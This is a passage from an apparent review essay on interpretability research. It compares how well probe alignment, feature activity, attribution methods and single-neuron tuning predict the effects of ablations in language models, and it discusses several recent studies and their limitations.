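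Ablation is a better test. In groups of 23, ablating the shared features changed 10.5% of answers on average, compared with 5.9% for the probe-only features and 1.0% for random features. The groups kept this order on held-out statements across five random seeds. The paper's headline figure of 27% comes from a group of 54 shared features, so it is not comparable with results for smaller groups. Ablating 96 shared features changed 31% of answers, but ablating all 126 changed only 10%, because the lowest-ranked features pushed the answer in the opposite direction.

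The most informative result came from ranking features by their activity as well as their alignment with the probe. The probe's output is approximately the sum of f × (w · d) over all features, so a feature contributes a lot only if it is aligned with the probe and active. Tiwari and colleagues trained a mask to find a small set of features whose contributions reproduced the probe's output. The table compares groups of 16 features with the whole probe direction.

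| What they removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features from the mask | 17.6% |
| 16 features high on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |

Removing the mask's 16 features changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction, though only 3 of them were among the 16 features most aligned with the probe. So the probe, combined with information about activity, did lead to features that the model uses. The probe's weights alone were a poor guide to importance, much as Haufe and colleagues had warned neuroscientists.

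The most aligned features had a weak effect even though removing them caused a larger disturbance, taking away 13.9% of the running list's overall magnitude, against 5.7% for the features high on both lists. In one test of the features high on both lists, 86 of the 90 answers that changed went from "True" to "False", so the role of these features is more specific than "truth". Ablating them did not make the model more honest, and its accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. These results come from one layer of one model.

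Probe directions also seem to matter during training. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained probes for 12 properties of words and short phrases, such as part of speech, at 19 stages in the training of two small models. They then measured how much of the prediction-error gradient lay along each probe's directions. In the larger model, from the 64th training step onwards, these probes captured more of the gradient than probes for random labels in 90% of measurements.

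For part of speech, however, the gradient's concentration along the probe's directions peaked early and then fell, while the probe continued to do well. A property can thus remain easy to decode after the model's predictions have become less sensitive to it. Wang and colleagues did not measure the effect of removing the directions, so the gradients are only indirect evidence about what the model uses.

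### Encoding a concept and choosing the next word

A model may need to recognise a concept without mentioning it. For example, if a harassment report contains a toxic quotation and the model has to continue it from the words "The platform", it may recognise the toxicity but predict "removed" as the next word. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, asked whether the features that make a concept detectable also determine the next word.

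The study replaced the model's neurons with a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reproduces what a layer computes from a small number of active features. For each prompt, it traced influence backwards through these features from a concept probe's score to get a concept graph, and from the next word's logit to get a next-word graph. It then removed the features that appeared in only one graph, or in both. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

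| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next word changed | Truthfulness score | Next word changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the concept graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next-word graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

This is a strong double dissociation for toxicity, and it also appeared in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The evidence for truthfulness is weaker. In Gemma, removing the concept-only features changed a quarter of the next words, and in Llama it left the truthfulness score at 0.11.

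Palit and colleagues conclude that "knowing and saying" rely on separable mechanisms. However, their method makes some separation likely, because they chose each group of features for its influence on the quantity they then measured and set aside the features that influence both. Removing these shared features lowered both concept scores in Gemma more than removing the concept-only features did, and often changed the next word as well. The experiment shows that some features affect one outcome and not the other, but the mechanisms could still overlap substantially.

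The test also covers only the next word the model says. The toxicity features could leave that word unchanged and still influence whether the model goes on to condemn the quotation. Similarly, Anthropic's second "green" feature had no effect on the model's answer to the question about grass but did affect its answer to the question about colour codes.

### Neurons for language and for reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found units with much more specific effects. They studied six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each task consisted of pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =".

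For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the highest scores. On each of the other tasks, they then replaced those neurons' activity with the same neurons' activity on the paired question. The table shows the average fall in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Domain of the selected neurons | Other tasks in the same domain | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
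| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Mean ablation and zero ablation gave similar results. The researchers excluded the task used to select the neurons, so the test avoids the most obvious circularity. But several of the eight language tasks are very similar. Some differ mainly in whether a noun has an irregular plural or an adjective before it, so neurons that matter for one are likely to matter for the other.

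Han and colleagues selected the neurons by attribution patching, which multiplies the difference in a neuron's activity between the two questions by the estimated effect of its activity on the answer. The difference in activity is a kind of selectivity, but a neuron also needs a large estimated effect to score well. The result therefore shows that neurons with an estimated effect on one language task have real effects on other language tasks and little effect on reasoning. It does not show that neurons tuned to language are the ones that cause language performance, because selecting by the difference in activity alone might not have found the same neurons.

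In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), which Han and colleagues cite, AlKhamissi and colleagues borrowed a method from brain imaging. They selected neurons by comparing activity during language with activity in a control condition, and showed that these neurons had a causal role in language tasks. The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. The strongly tuned language neurons did matter, as did the number units in Lakretz's recurrent network and the neurons that separated true from false statements in Ahmad's study.

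Word meaning alone probably doesn't explain the division between domains. Physical tasks mention objects and social tasks mention people, so a model might use different neurons because the words differ. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, which can represent such words but could not do the reasoning tasks. GPT-2 separated language from the other domains but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

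### Finding units that a model can lose

A ranking should also identify units that don't matter. Eswar and colleagues tested this on five models by zeroing the rows of weights that each ranking placed lowest. When they ranked rows by average activity, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity reached about 140,000, which is worse than treating all of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary as equally likely.

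Attribution methods, which estimate each row's effect on the prediction, did far better in all five models. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral starting point to the actual activity. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output's score among the units of the last layer, then divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, and so on back through the network.

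Eswar and colleagues identified the source of much of the advantage by running a control for each attribution method. They zeroed random rows, taking the same number from each layer as the method had.

| Ranking | Perplexity without its lowest 30% | Random rows from the same layers |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,301 |
| LRP | 830 | 459 |
| Both combined | 66 | not given |

Zeroing random rows from the right layers worked about a hundred times better than zeroing the rows with the lowest average activity. Integrated gradients did considerably better still by choosing the right rows within each layer. LRP did worse than random rows from the same layers, so its success at this setting came from choosing layers. Integrated gradients and LRP were most reliable where they agreed. Zeroing only the rows that both placed in the lowest 30% gave a perplexity of 11, though this also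 zeroed fewer rows.

Average activity doesn't measure selectivity, because a row that outputs 5 on every token would rank high without encoding anything about the text. The audit is therefore evidence against assuming that units with low average activity are useless, but it doesn't test whether selective units matter.

It also seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues' finding that a model needs only its most active neurons. According to inneratom-ai, they kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and zeroed the rest, and the model's prediction error rose by just 2.9%. However, they chose the neurons afresh for every token. Zeroing a neuron that is already close to zero barely changes the running list at that moment. If a neuron has an activity of 10 on one token in a thousand and zero on the others, its average is 0.01, so a ranking by average activity would discard it, even if it is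 essential on that one token.

### Single neurons as units

If most neurons have one function, as a recent defence of single neurons holds, it is easier to compare selectivity with causal contribution. Researchers can rank the network's own neurons and avoid the problems that come with fitted directions and features. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

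Researchers who work with single neurons should compute tuning separately for the positive and negative poles of each neuron's activity, and intervene on each pole separately. Suppose that a neuron has an activity of +2 on text about ships, −2 on text about tax, and near zero otherwise. Its average over an equal mixture of ship and tax text is zero, so a selectivity score that uses the average could miss both responses.

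Cammarata's estimate concerns what neurons respond to, so it doesn't show how many of these neurons the model needs. A neuron that responds to one clear feature may have a duplicate, or later layers may not use it. Cammarata's essay describes an unused pattern in an early image model, where a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons. Researchers, including Cammarata, thought this stored the car signal so that later neurons could recover it, but Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

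Shone and Dunlap get closer to measuring causal effect. They examine what each neuron adds to the output, then test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This supports comparing neurons from different layers by the words they promote, although the effect of the same contribution may still depend on the layers that follow.

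Their finding that a neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once describes what the neuron contributes, but doesn't show how much that contribution matters. Their work on facts suggests caution about using single ablations to measure this. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Someone who ablated them one at a time might conclude that none of them mattered.

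A companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), selected neurons by both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Adding these neurons' output to the model steered its behaviour about as well as trained methods did, which is good evidence that readable neurons can have the expected effects. Because the selection used both criteria, the result doesn't show how well neurons chosen only by what activates them would steer the model. One could test this by taking neurons with equally sharp tuning for a concept, splitting them by whether their output also promotes it, and comparing how well the two groups steer the model.

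Larger models need more neurons for each token, as inneratom-ai found, so ablating one neuron at a time may be less informative in them. Even a well-tuned neuron may contribute very little to a prediction, and researchers will need to test neurons in groups to see whether tuning predicts effect on the output.
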